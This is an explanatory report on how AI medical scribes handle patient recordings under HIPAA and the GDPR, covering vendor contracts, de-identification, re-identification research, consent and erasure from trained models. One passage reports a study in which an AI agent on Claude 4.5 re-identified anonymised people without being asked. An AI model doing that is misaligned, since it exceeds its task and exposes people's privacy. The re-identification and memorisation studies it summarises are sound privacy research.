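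Doctors who sign up for the product on their own accept harsher terms. Abridge's agreement for individual clinicians, last updated in November 2025, makes the doctor alone responsible for obtaining the patient's consent. If somebody sues Abridge because the doctor broke the terms, which presumably includes failing to ask for consent, the doctor must pay for the company's defence and any damages. Abridge can change the terms for the future by publishing new ones, and a doctor who disagrees can only stop using the product. A doctor in a small practice therefore takes on more legal responsibility for consent than a government hospital does, and has far less ability to find out what the patient is consenting to.

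### OpenAI's terms for health data

A scribe vendor that rents its language model must also sign a contract with the model's provider. OpenAI publishes a healthcare addendum with a BAA for customers that handle PHI. The addendum's version number suggests it dates from November 2024, and OpenAI may have revised it since. It covers both hospitals that use OpenAI's services directly and companies that serve hospitals. When a scribe vendor is the customer, OpenAI has no contract with the hospital and relies on the vendor for every assurance about patients.

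The main assurance is a warranty, a promise that something is true, with liability if it isn't. The vendor warrants that any consents OpenAI might need to process the PHI exist and are "reasonably documented". OpenAI doesn't need a copy of the consent form or any information about what each patient accepted or refused. The vendor doesn't ask patients itself, but relies on a promise from the hospital, which relies on its doctors and their charts. If the allegation against Sharp HealthCare is true and the scribe software inserted statements of consent automatically, the warranty in such a chain could rest on a statement that no human wrote.

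OpenAI also requires the vendor to ensure that neither it nor any hospital it serves has agreed to a patient's request under HIPAA (45 CFR 164.522) to limit the use of their data, if the limit may affect OpenAI's use of PHI. The vendor must also ensure that no hospital's public privacy notice contains such a limit. Under the US health department's sample BAA, the hospital instead notifies its business associate of any restriction it has accepted.

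OpenAI has a reasonable case for this, because it processes requests for a very large number of customers and can't look up what a clinic in Ohio told one patient before it summarises her transcript. The vendor is better placed to hold back the transcripts of patients with special terms, but it can do so only if hospitals tell it about each of those patients, and the addendum provides no method for that.

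Under HIPAA, companies are generally expected to limit PHI to the minimum necessary for the task. OpenAI agrees in the addendum to make reasonable efforts to do this, but its customers also agree that whatever they send is already the minimum. OpenAI has no duty under the addendum to question a vendor that sends a full transcript with the patient's name when a shortened one without it would have been enough.

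The most useful provision for patients requires vendors that send PHI through OpenAI's programming interface to use its "Zero Retention" version, in which OpenAI processes the content without saving it or logging it for human review. If OpenAI keeps no transcript, it can't lose the transcript in a later breach or find a new use for it. This protects patients equally whether or not they read the consent form. But the scribe vendor and its cloud host still have their own copies, and the hospital has to trust the vendor to have the right setting switched on. The addendum also allows PHI in ChatGPT Enterprise, which it lists separately from the zero-retention service. A hospital that hears only that its vendor "has a BAA with OpenAI" therefore doesn't know whether OpenAI keeps anything.

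### Where the patient's refusal goes

Under 45 CFR 164.522, an American patient may ask a hospital to restrict how it uses or discloses her PHI for treatment, payment or operations. The hospital can refuse for any reason. The main exception is that if she has paid for a service in full herself, the hospital must agree not to tell her health plan about it for payment or operations, unless another law requires the disclosure. A hospital that agrees to a restriction must follow it except in an emergency, but it can usually end the restriction for future information by telling her.

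The patient from the earlier example agreed to the scribe but refused to let her recording train commercial models. HIPAA counts the creation of de-identified data as a health care operation, so she could ask the hospital to keep her transcript out of it. If the hospital printed a box for refusing and accepted her form with the box ticked, it has arguably agreed to that restriction. Suppose now that it bought the scribe on terms like Abridge's government template, and that the vendor rents a model on terms like OpenAI's. (The pairing is hypothetical, as neither document links the two companies.)

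The hospital has then made two conflicting promises. It told the patient that nobody would use her recording for training, but it gave the vendor the right to de-identify PHI, including hers, and to train at least some models on the result. The template has no procedure for excluding one patient. The hospital could negotiate an exclusion in the statement of work, but the vendor's software would have to be able to mark her recording and keep it out of the de-identified dataset. It could try to delete her data before the vendor de-identifies them, if it knows when that happens. Or it could leave the scribe off during her visits. Only the last option is entirely within the hospital's control, but it means she goes without the scribe, which she had agreed to.

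Her refusal causes less trouble at the model provider. If the vendor uses the zero-retention service, OpenAI produces the draft note and keeps nothing, so a ban on training doesn't interfere with its work. But if she had asked that only the scribe vendor handle her recording, and the hospital had agreed, the vendor would break its promise to OpenAI by sending her transcript. A vendor could avoid this risk by telling its hospitals not to accept such requests, and since hospitals are free to turn most requests down, many would probably agree.

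If the vendor also uses annotators, they receive her transcript under the BAA's general restrictions. Unless the vendor has marked it, the annotators can't distinguish it from the transcript of a patient who agreed to everything.

How far a refusal gets depends mostly on how many companies have to cooperate:

| What the patient refuses | Must the hospital agree? | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
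| Any recording of the visit | Yes where state law requires her consent, as in California; HIPAA alone does not require it | The hospital, by leaving the scribe off |
| Disclosure to her insurer of a visit she paid for in full | Usually yes, under HIPAA | The hospital and any company that does its billing |
| Use of her de-identified transcript for training | No | The hospital, the scribe vendor and anyone who prepares training data for it |
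| Processing by any company except the scribe vendor | No | The scribe vendor, which may be unable to write notes without its suppliers |

A hospital could avoid most of these difficulties by refusing for all its patients. If its contract barred training on any patient's data, de-identified or not, the vendor would have no individual choices to track and could pass the same ban to each supplier. Contracts suit uniform rules like this. The patient in the example would get what she wanted, but through the hospital's decision rather than her own, and a patient who wanted to contribute her transcript could not.

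### Whether she can check

A patient who doubts that the companies respected her choice might start by asking for the recording, as Gail Renee Raphael did in Washington state. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* reports that an automated scribe was listening during her last visit with her primary care doctor, a telehealth appointment in March 2026, and that her attempt to obtain the recording led to an unusual lawsuit. A Clark County Superior Court judge ruled against her in *Raphael v. Mantei*, the case mentioned earlier for its comparison of exam-room audio to handwritten notes. The AMA, which reported the ruling, is not a neutral observer because it filed a brief in the case.

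The comparison with handwritten notes is partly right. Doctors have always taken notes during visits and thrown them away after writing up the record, and few patients felt deprived. If the audio counted as part of the medical record, clinics might have to store years of intimate conversations, creating its own privacy risk. But a recording includes everything the patient said, in her own voice, rather than only what the doctor chose to write down. Doctors also don't usually send their handwritten notes to a technology company that may use them to improve a product. Even if the judge is right about the clinic's filing duties, the patient could still have less access to her own words than the vendor has.

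A trial court's decision doesn't bind other courts, which may disagree, but the contracts already leave a lot of room for the same outcome. HIPAA's right of access covers the "designated record set", roughly the medical and billing records and whatever else a provider uses to make decisions about patients. Abridge's government template lets the hospital determine whether PHI belongs to that set. OpenAI and its customers agree that OpenAI holds no such records, and that if a patient asks OpenAI for access, it need only forward her request to the customer. In a chain with a scribe vendor, that customer is the vendor, so someone must still forward her request to the hospital.

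She could also ask the hospital for an "accounting", a list of disclosures that HIPAA entitles patients to receive. The standard accounting leaves out disclosures for treatment, payment and operations, which are the grounds on which hospitals send data to scribe vendors, so her list would most likely include no company in the chain. These rules help explain why the patients suing Sutter and MemorialCare could only guess at what happened to their recordings.

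### What European law adds

A patient in the EU has a much better chance of learning who holds her data. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may handle personal data only on the controller's documented instructions and needs the controller's written authorization before engaging a sub-processor. The processor must impose the same data protection obligations on the sub-processor and remains liable to the controller if the sub-processor fails to meet them.

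The controller, here the hospital, can authorise sub-processors one at a time or in general. If it does so one at a time and doesn't answer a request by the deadline, the answer counts as no. If it gives a general authorization, the vendor must actively tell it about planned changes and allow enough time to object. A web page that the vendor may update after adding a supplier would not be good enough. (Abridge doesn't have to meet this standard with its government template, which licenses the service only for use within the United States.)

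In July 2024, Denmark's data protection authority asked the EDPB, among other things, whether a controller must identify only the companies its processor engages directly or also every supplier further down the chain. In *Opinion 22/2024* (2024), adopted that October, the EDPB answered that the controller should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available at all times, however low the risk. Processors should supply these details without waiting for a request and keep them up to date.

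The EDPB justifies this partly by the rights of the people whose data are processed. In a 2023 case about Austria's postal company, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person who asks who has received her data is generally entitled to the actual names, rather than categories such as "IT providers". A controller must also tell each recipient about a correction or erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. Without a complete list of recipients, a hospital can't give a patient the names of the cloud host, the model provider and the annotation contractor, or know whom to contact if she wants her data corrected or erased.

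The regulators were more lenient about the contracts. A hospital must verify that each company in the chain offers "sufficient guarantees" of protecting the data, and should check more thoroughly when the risk is high, as it may well be with health data. But it does not have to request every sub-processing contract. It can decide case by case, and may rely on information from its own vendor unless that information looks incomplete or wrong.

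The hospital imagined earlier, with 20 AI tools and eight sub-processors for each, would have to collect and read 160 sub-processing contracts, not counting the sub-processors' contracts with their own suppliers. Large cloud companies rarely change their standard terms for one clinic, and Article 28 makes the vendor responsible for its suppliers. Most hospital lawyers would probably do better to focus on the vendor's contract and on the two or three suppliers whose staff can read transcripts.

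Still, a hospital can satisfy its duty to know who the annotators are without seeing whether their contract bars them from keeping transcripts. The hospital may have only the vendor's word that the contract does. Even a perfect contract wouldn't prove that the annotators' software keeps each patient's file separate. The EDPB mentions on-site audits and outside audit reports as ways to check a processor, but leaves the choice of method to the controller.

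Article 28 also works better for passing down the hospital's instructions than the patient's choices. If the hospital instructs its vendor that nobody may train on any recording, the vendor must bind its sub-processors to the same rule. If the instruction is to exclude patients who refused, every company that might train on the recordings also needs to know which patients refused and when one of them changes her mind. The Danish authority did not ask the EDPB how companies should share this information, and the EDPB's opinion does not describe a method.

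Even a list that meets the EDPB's standard would be incomplete from the patient's point of view, because it covers only the hospital's processors. Once a vendor becomes a controller by building its own product with the data, the suppliers it uses for that product belong on the vendor's list, not the hospital's. The GDPR imposes no duties on anyone for holding truly anonymous data. Abridge's web page for its government customers has a similar gap, since it covers suppliers with access to PHI and need not mention a company that receives only de-identified data.

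The table of the scribe recording's journey has eight holders, and such lists would normally cover only the first five, from the hospital to the annotation contractor. They could leave out the owner of the de-identified dataset, the developer that trains on it and the developer's customers. The patient's refusal was about training, so a hospital could have every required name on file and still be unable to tell her whether anyone had respected it.

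## De-identification and reuse for model training

In the United States, a patient's say over her transcript usually ends when someone de-identifies it. The scribe vendor can then keep it, sell it or train a model on it without her authorization, as far as its contract with the hospital allows.

### HIPAA's two methods

The eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information* sets out two ways for a hospital, or a vendor whose BAA permits it, to de-identify data. Under the Safe Harbor method, the hospital or vendor removes 18 types of identifier that relate to the patient or to her relatives, employers and household members. These include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, dates more exact than a year, and places smaller than a state, except for the first three digits of most zip codes. The last type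 covers any other unique number, characteristic or code. The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that what remains could identify someone.

Under the other method, Expert Determination, a person with suitable statistical training determines that the risk of the expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small", taking into account other information the recipient could reasonably get, and documents the analysis. The expert can therefore keep details that Safe Harbor's fixed list would remove, such as the exact date of an operation. The US health department's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information*, first issued in 2012, sets no numerical threshold for "very small" and requires no particular degree. Some experts put an end date on their certificates because technology changes, but data that the hospital has already handed over do not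 automatically lose their de-identified status when a certificate expires.

HHS accepts that data de-identified by either method carry some risk of identification, but HIPAA no longer restricts their use or disclosure. The hospital doesn't have to tell patients or make the recipient sign an agreement, although it may ask the recipient to promise not to re-identify people. If the hospital or its vendor works out who a patient is, the data become PHI again. HIPAA doesn't restrict re-identification by a recipient that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, but some states do. California, for example, forbids most re-identification of patient data.

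HIPAA lets the hospital keep a link to the patient by attaching a code to each de-identified record and holding the key, provided that it doesn't derive the code from information about the patient or reveal how to reverse it. In principle, the hospital could use these codes to find the transcript of someone who later changed her mind. But the hospital doesn't have to create them, and the dataset's new owner would still have to agree to delete the record.

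What a company needs before it can train on patient data therefore depends on the form of the data:

| Form of the data | What is still in it | When a company may train on it without patients' authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable PHI | Everything | If training counts as the hospital's operations, or a review board waives authorization for research |
| Limited data set | Dates, towns and zip codes, but no names or contact details | For research, public health or the hospital's operations, under an agreement not to identify patients |
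| De-identified data | Whatever Safe Harbor or the expert allows | For any purpose |

### Why conversations are hard to de-identify

Identifying details are harder to remove from a transcript than from a table of laboratory results. A technician can delete the table's "date of birth" column, but a patient may mention at any point in a transcript that she taught the mayor's children piano. HHS applies the same standard to free text as to tables, so a hospital must remove an identifier wherever it appears, if it is recognisable as one. In one HHS example, a note records that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, which the hospital must remove. In another, "Newark, NJ" appears alone in a patient's intake notes and may stay, because it is unclear whether it refers to her home or to the place where she crashed her car.

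Hospitals and vendors have too many notes to check by hand, so they rely mostly on software to remove identifiers, and it misses some. In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) compared tools on 100 children's cancer care notes from a Texas hospital. Trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers in the notes. Two purpose-built systems found 76% and 80% of them, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the language model with the best overall score, found 96%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the system that found 76%, because it normally uses a list of each patient's known identifiers and the researchers ran it without one.

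Even at 96%, 211 identifiers remained in the text, or about two per note. Nearly three quarters of marked identifiers were dates, and a stray date seldom reveals who someone is. But 61 of the 211 were local details, such as the hospital's abbreviation or the name of a building, which can narrow the search considerably when the patient is a child with a rare cancer. After the researchers told the model to look for most of these local categories, it missed only 13 of the 61. The models also removed 414 items that the human annotators hadn't marked. An expert reviewed 49 of them and judged every one to be a real identifier, so even a high score against human annotation may understate how many identifiers a tool misses.

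A vendor that pools notes from hundreds of hospitals would need this kind of local knowledge for each one. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a trained tool that found 39% of the names in nursing notes from a collection it hadn't been trained on, while simple dictionary-based tools found 97%.

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a note's remaining text could still lead back to a patient even if the software caught everything on the list. They ran 222,949 notes on 170,283 NYU Langone patients through a standard de-identification tool, then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough and type of insurance, whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area, and the year and month of the note. They used these predictions to select a group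 of matching people from a patient database and calculated the chance of picking the right patient from that group at random.

At best, the attacker had a 0.34% chance of naming the right patient, about 37 times better than always guessing the most common answers, and couldn't tell which guesses were right. The attacker in this test also had a database of all the patients and a large set of the hospital's own notes to learn from, which few outsiders would have. But the test used a small language model from 2018, and a real attacker would look for further clues instead of picking at random.

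Jiang and colleagues also measured how well a model could predict a patient's borough, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the de-identified note and 82.8 from the original. Removing the identifiers made the model only a little worse at predicting where patients lived. To lower the score much further, a hospital would have to remove the medical content that makes the notes worth sharing.

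*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) suggests what a better-equipped attacker could do, though it did not use medical records. In one set of 20 cases, an AI agent running on GPT-5 linked anonymised material to the right person 19 times when asked to. Claude 4.5 did so 16 times without being asked. Both models are now more than a year old. For most patients, the risk from a de-identified transcript is probably still small, because someone would have to want to identify them. The risk is larger for people with unusual lives or rare illnesses. It also grows as the tools improve, since a dataset that a company has already copied does not change.

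A hospital that knows of these studies can still use Safe Harbor because, according to HHS, knowing about research on re-identification does not amount to "actual knowledge" that a recipient could identify the people in a particular dataset.

Voice recordings are even harder to de-identify. Safe Harbor lists voice prints as identifiers, and although a recording is not itself a voice print, software can make one from it. *Perceptual implications of automatic anonymization in pathological speech* (2025) explains that pitch, habits of speech and the resonance of the vocal tract all carry information about a speaker's identity. Some of these features also help clinicians recognise disease, so a program that disguises the voice can also remove symptoms. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (2026) presents a system that adjusts the disguise to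 the medical question. Its developers validated it on 14 clinical tasks in five languages, including some on cognitive and voice disorders.

Average results for speech anonymisation systems can hide large differences between speakers. Dufour, Magron and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization*, found that some speakers were easy to re-identify and others very hard. Who was at risk changed with the attacker, the anonymisation method and the amount of speech available, so a vendor can't identify the vulnerable patients in advance and exclude their recordings. The safest course for a scribe vendor is to delete the audio and keep only the text, but then it can't use the recordings to improve its speech recognition.

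### Whether training counts as the hospital's operations

De-identification removes detail that is useful to developers, so some vendors would rather train on the original transcripts. HIPAA then applies in full. In *AI Contracts in Health Care*, the law firm Foley & Lardner warns vendors against relying on contract phrases such as "improving services". In its view, a vendor needs each patient's authorization unless it has a strong case that the training is part of the hospital's health care operations.

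The wording of the rules gives the vendor's side some support. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) includes quality assessment and improvement among a hospital's operations. If a scribe repeatedly mistranscribes drug names, correcting it improves the hospital's records. The rules also allow "data aggregation", in which a business associate combines PHI from several hospitals for analyses that relate to those hospitals' operations. A vendor could argue that it needs pooled transcripts to find errors too rare to show up at a single hospital.

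But the definition covers activities "of the covered entity", meaning the hospital. Quality improvement studies don't qualify if their primary purpose is to produce generalizable knowledge, because HIPAA treats that as research, which has its own authorization rules. Data aggregation also has to serve the hospitals that supplied the data. A vendor that builds a new product and sells it to a hospital in another state would struggle to describe this as an analysis for the hospitals whose patients it recorded.

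HIPAA's rules on health care operations do not mention model training, so whether they cover it depends largely on who will use the result. Adapting a scribe to one hospital's own doctors is fairly easy to defend as that hospital's operations. Improving a shared product that the hospital also uses is debatable, and developing a separate product for other customers seems hard to defend. Payment could weaken the vendor's position, because HIPAA generally forbids the sale of PHI without patients' authorization and its definition of a sale includes indirect payment. If a vendor offered a discount in return for the right to train its own product on identifiable recordings, a regulator might well treat the discount as payment for the recordings.

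A vendor can avoid the dispute by de-identifying the transcripts first, because that step counts as one of the hospital's operations even if the hospital never uses the result. A company that could not lawfully train its new product on a patient's named transcript can train on the same conversation once its software has removed her name. This meets most of her concern if she objected because someone might recognise her, but it does not address an objection to the product itself.

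### The European test

The GDPR puts more weight on the purpose. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a controller must collect data for specified purposes and may not later use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. The GDPR does not treat further use for scientific research, with safeguards, as incompatible, but the controller still needs a legal basis and a separate justification for using health data. *Training AI on health data*, an article by the international law firm Kennedys, cautions that the research exemption is interpreted strictly and may not cover commercial product development, depending on the country. A scribe vendor in the EU therefore can't assume that calling its model training "research" will satisfy the GDPR.

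A company holding patient data cannot assume that removing names takes the data outside the GDPR, which stops applying only when data are anonymous. Data are anonymous if no one could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, and removing the identifiers on HIPAA's Safe Harbor list does not settle whether that is so. It was long unclear whether this test considered only the means of the company holding the data or also those of the hospital that kept the key linking records to patients.

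The EU's Court of Justice considered this question in September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*. After Spain's Banco Popular collapsed, the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without the key. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, that the Board's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte.

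The Court held that coded data can be personal data for the body that holds the key but not for a recipient that has no reasonable way to identify anyone. Because the Board held the key and was collecting personal data, it had to tell people about the recipient when it collected their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court was applying the data protection rules for EU institutions, which define personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

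A hospital that sends coded transcripts to a developer would be in much the same position as the Board. It would need a legal basis for sending them and would have to tell patients about the developer, at least by category. The GDPR might not apply to the developer if it could not identify anyone. That is harder to show for conversations than for a column of blood pressures, because the words may identify the patient without any key, and results like those from NYU and the AI agents weaken the developer's case. Telling patients about the transfer does not let them veto it unless consent is the legal basis.

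In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing a version of this test into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The Commission also proposed a definition of scientific research that allows for commercial aims, which would help vendors with the purpose problem. In February 2026, the EDPB and the EDPS urged lawmakers to reject the new definition of personal data because it went well beyond the Court's rulings. The changes can take effect only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on them.

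### What hospitals share and what patients hear

*How Mayo Clinic manages patient data privacy, consent in licensing deals*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a June 2020 investigation by the news site STAT, reports that the American hospital system had given 16 technology companies access to de-identified patient data in two years. The deals had brought in less than $5 million, compared with yearly revenue of about $13 billion. Mayo said that it did not sell data to brokers, that an outside expert checked the de-identification, and that it was introducing technology to keep the data under its own control. It also admitted that its consent forms were several years old and that ideas about privacy had changed. A group of executives, doctors and lawyers was considering whether to give patients specific notices or a way to opt out.

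The business has grown since then. Mayo Clinic now advertises a programme that offers companies de-identified records tracking patients over time, to speed up their product development. MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* (2026) reported that Mayo's former AI compliance lead, Traci Tamiko Eto, sued it in federal court in July 2026. Eto says she warned in early 2024 that some de-identification processes had not gone through proper internal review, and that her supervisor replied that revisiting them would slow down research and make Mayo lose its competitive advantage. She alleges that Mayo later fired her in retaliation. Mayo declined to discuss the lawsuit but said that it follows the law and respects patients' privacy. No court has tested Eto's account, but if it is accurate, Mayo had a commercial reason to skip a check that patients depended on.

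Few hospitals have Mayo's resources, and many seem to have thought less about the subject. Kusterbeck describes a 2024 study in which Brian Jackson of the University of Utah, Bonnie Kaplan of Yale and their colleagues interviewed and surveyed 24 informatics leaders at American health organisations. Most organisations had no specific policy on sharing clinical data with outsiders, even with companies. Some of those in charge of sharing arrangements did not know whether a policy existed. Many said their hospital had no well-developed technical means of letting a patient opt out. A sample of 24 people can't show how common these practices are nationally, but a patient's question would eventually reach these leaders.

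Jackson also points out that ethics boards examine academic studies much more closely than commercial deals. A doctoral student who wants to read 200 charts must usually apply to a review board, but a hospital can sell de-identified data to a drug company without formal ethics review.

Patients who object after their data has been shared have few grounds to sue. Matt Dinerstein stayed at the University of Chicago's hospital in 2015. The university later gave Google several years of patient records for research on predicting medical events. The records had names removed but still included treatment dates and doctors' free-text notes. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method does not allow those dates, although HIPAA permits them in a limited data set for research. In *Dinerstein v. Google*, filed in 2019, he argued that the university had broken its privacy promises to patients and had in effect sold the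 records, since it received a licence to use the resulting models. He also argued that Google could easily identify the patients using the other data it holds about people.

A federal judge dismissed Dinerstein's case in 2020. In 2023 the appeals court in Chicago agreed that it could not continue, finding that he had not plausibly alleged a concrete injury. He did not claim that Google had identified him or tried to, and Google's contract with the university forbade it to do so. The court therefore did not need to decide whether the university had broken its promise. The ruling makes sense if exposure is the only wrong at stake, but it means that a federal court may not hear a complaint from a patient who objects to a company using her records to build a product.

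### Purposes that nobody can name yet

Instead of training on patient data without consent, a hospital could ask every patient for permission, which would at least respect those who say no. Those who say yes would be agreeing to open-ended use, including in products the vendor has not yet planned. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025), by two researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, argues that people can consent to the first use of their data in training but not in any meaningful way to everything the trained model may later produce, which it calls the scope problem. In its example, a voice actor agrees to record material for audiobooks, and the same model could then imitate the actor giving financial advice or endorsing a politician. Nobody could have listed all these uses on the consent form.

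A patient can consent to surgery without knowing how it will turn out, but she knows what the surgeon is trying to do. When patient data is used to train a general-purpose model, even the developer may not yet know what the model is for.

A change in training methods has made it harder for consent forms to name what brain data will be used for. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers used to build a model for a single task. To detect epileptic seizures, they needed experts to mark each stretch of a brain recording as "seizure" or "non-seizure", so they had to choose the purpose before training began, and a consent form could have named it. Brain foundation models learn from large amounts of unlabelled recordings by filling in missing stretches of signal, and developers choose the tasks afterwards. One such model, BrainWave,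 needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. A recording contributed to epilepsy research could therefore help build a test for dementia, or a product with no medical use.

Pistilli and Trevelin's argument is strongest against this kind of model. It is weaker against a scribe vendor that promises to use transcripts only to make its scribe more accurate, since a patient can accept or refuse that purpose without foreseeing every sentence the scribe will write. But companies often prefer not to limit how they can use data, because data that can serve any purpose are worth more to them.

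Combining datasets adds another difficulty. According to Hanley and colleagues, developers often join old clinical and research recordings, some collected decades ago, with new streams from commercial devices. The people in them agreed to different things, or were never asked. Suppose a developer pools three collections:

- Donors to the first allowed any medical research.
- Donors to the second allowed research by non-profit bodies only.
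- Donors to the third allowed research on epilepsy only.

To respect everyone's consent, the developer could use the finished model only for non-profit epilepsy research, the one purpose that all three groups accepted. Each added collection can narrow the permitted uses but never widen them, yet a foundation model is valuable because it has many uses. The developer could leave out the collections with stricter terms, but it would then have less data, and perhaps none from patients with a particular disease. If it ignores the differences in consent and trains on everything, nobody can easily separate the contributions afterwards, which also limits what withdrawing consent can achieve.

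### Objections other than privacy

Supporters of reuse can answer that this worry about consent is out of proportion to the harm. In *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) review the evidence and conclude that the risk is "very low" when the text is de-identified and kept in a secure environment. A missed first name or birth date seldom identifies anyone on its own. An odd detail, such as a patient's flat on the 14th floor of a block with a broken lift, would help only someone who already knew about it, and that person could search for only one patient at a time. Some tools also replace real names with invented ones, so a reader can't tell which name the software missed.

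Leaving the text unused also harms patients. Much of the important information in mental health records is in free text, and Ford and colleagues warn that restricting research to coded data would leave mental health patients with less evidence about their care. Similarly, an AI scribe trained on too few speakers with strong accents will make more mistakes in their notes, so a refusal that protects one patient can make the product slightly worse for others like her.

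Ford and colleagues make a good argument for letting approved researchers work on de-identified notes inside a controlled system. Their argument supports a vendor's training dataset much less, because it depends on the secure environment as well as on de-identification. HIPAA does not require a secure environment for de-identified data, and the same permissive rule applies whether a company keeps a de-identified transcript in a monitored system or sells copies.

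Even if the risk of exposure were zero, some patients would object. A woman whose insurer refused to pay for her treatment may not want her words used to help build software that reviews insurance claims. Her objection is to the purpose, which removing her name doesn't change. De-identification makes her position worse, because the company may then be unable to find her transcript and leave it out.

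Other patients object to companies and health systems profiting from their data. Matthew McCoy, a medical ethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Kusterbeck that patients risk being exploited when they bear the risks of sharing while companies and health systems take the gains. He wants patients to have a right to opt out, and he wants communities to share in the benefits when their data are used. Mayo's early deals earned it less than 0.04% of a year's revenue, which suggests that money wasn't its main reason for sharing data. That figure excludes anything the 16 companies earned from their products.

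Objections to companies profiting from patient data are not always strong. Doctors learn from every patient they treat and charge later patients for care that draws on that experience, and nobody thinks they need permission. If a company uses de-identified notes to make a scribe more accurate, and patients get better records, it is hard to say that the company wronged them just by making money. The objection is more serious when the hospital hides the deal, when the product is too expensive for the patients whose records went into it, or when the product works against those patients. A hospital can address some of these problems in its contracts by publishing the agreement, ruling out certain products or negotiating a lower price, which an individual patient can't do by ticking a box on a consent form.

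## Withdrawing consent after a model has been trained

Some months after the visit, the patient in the example withdraws all her consent. To honor this fully, the companies in the chain would have to stop recording her, delete the records they hold, remove her transcript from their training datasets, remove its influence from models they have already trained, and ensure that other firms do the same for any models derived from those. Her doctor can stop the recording by leaving the scribe off. Each later step is harder, and the law requires less of it.

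### What the law requires at each stage

HIPAA lets a patient revoke an authorization in writing at any time, but the hospital never needed her authorization to use the scribe, so she may have nothing to revoke. Revocation also does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on the authorization. If a vendor had asked patients to authorize training on their named transcripts, a patient who later revoked could keep her transcript out of the next training run, but the vendor could keep the model already trained on it. HIPAA gives patients no general right to erasure, and state laws require hospitals to keep medical records for years.

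Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and processing that relied on the consent before it was withdrawn stays lawful. Article 17 requires the controller to erase the data unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. A hospital normally has such a ground for the medical note, but it would struggle to find one for audio that a vendor keeps only to improve a product. There is an exception for research where erasure would make the project impossible or seriously impair it.

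| Stage | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Recording future visits | No duty to stop, though state recording law may impose one | The hospital must stop if consent was its legal basis |
| Stored audio, transcripts and notes | No right to erasure | Erasure, unless the controller has another ground for keeping them |
| Training datasets | Revocation stops new uses of PHI that needed her authorization; de-identified data stay | Erasure if the data are still personal, with the exception for research |
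| The trained model | No specific rule | Depends on whether the model is anonymous |
| Models derived from it | No specific rule | The same question arises for each model |

The patient in the example refused commercial training from the start, so a European vendor that relied on consent and trained on her transcript anyway would have acted unlawfully. A patient who agreed to training and then changed her mind is in a weaker position, because the training was lawful when it happened, but she could still object to the vendor keeping and running the model if it contains her data.

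### When a model contains personal data

Training adjusts a model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, so that the model gets better at predicting the training text. The trained model does not store transcripts as files, but its parameters sometimes allow it to reproduce a passage word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured how much patient data language models reproduce in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*. They trained two small models to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System with the identifying details deliberately left in. Across 10,000 outputs, one of the models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information (PHI): 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers also read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original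 records and found 98 details that fall outside the usual definition of PHI but may still be sensitive, such as a history of drug use. De-identifying the records before training would therefore have prevented much of this disclosure, but not all of it.

The model copied much more when given longer prompts. When the researchers supplied 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), 2.3% of its responses contained a run of 30 tokens copied from the training record. With 500 tokens, 28.2% did. Even before the Yale training, the figure for the longer prompts was 7.2%, probably because clinical notes share so much standard wording. An outsider would usually need a good part of a patient's record to get the rest. Developers can't easily prevent copying by training for less time, either. In a test on the other model, copying rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnoses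 kept improving until the seventh.

A model that only sorts patients into categories has much less opportunity to leak training data. In *REMEDI*, Sharma, Chunchu and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on 30,257 hospital records to predict which of ten common conditions a patient had. They tried to tell from each model's errors whether a given record had been in the training data. Their main comparisons scored 0.06 or less on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 1 (certainty), before they had tried to remove any data from the models.

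Ireland's data protection authority asked the EU's other regulators whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. They replied in the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it is not always, and that authorities must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract any individual's personal training data from its parameters or obtain that data by querying it, even by accident. As elsewhere in the GDPR, authorities consider only means reasonably likely to be used, including by outsiders who were never supposed to have access. The developer must supply evidence that the model is anonymous.

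A model that outputs names from patient records would probably fail this test, while a classifier like those in *REMEDI* is much more likely to pass. The EDPB wrote the opinion nine months before the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*. Since that ruling, a hospital that merely runs another organisation's model may argue that only its own means of identifying people count.

If a model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, even if the developer trained it unlawfully, and a patient's withdrawal has no legal effect on the model. Otherwise, the developer is still processing personal data and needs a legal basis. A developer that relied on consent alone loses that basis for any patient who withdraws.

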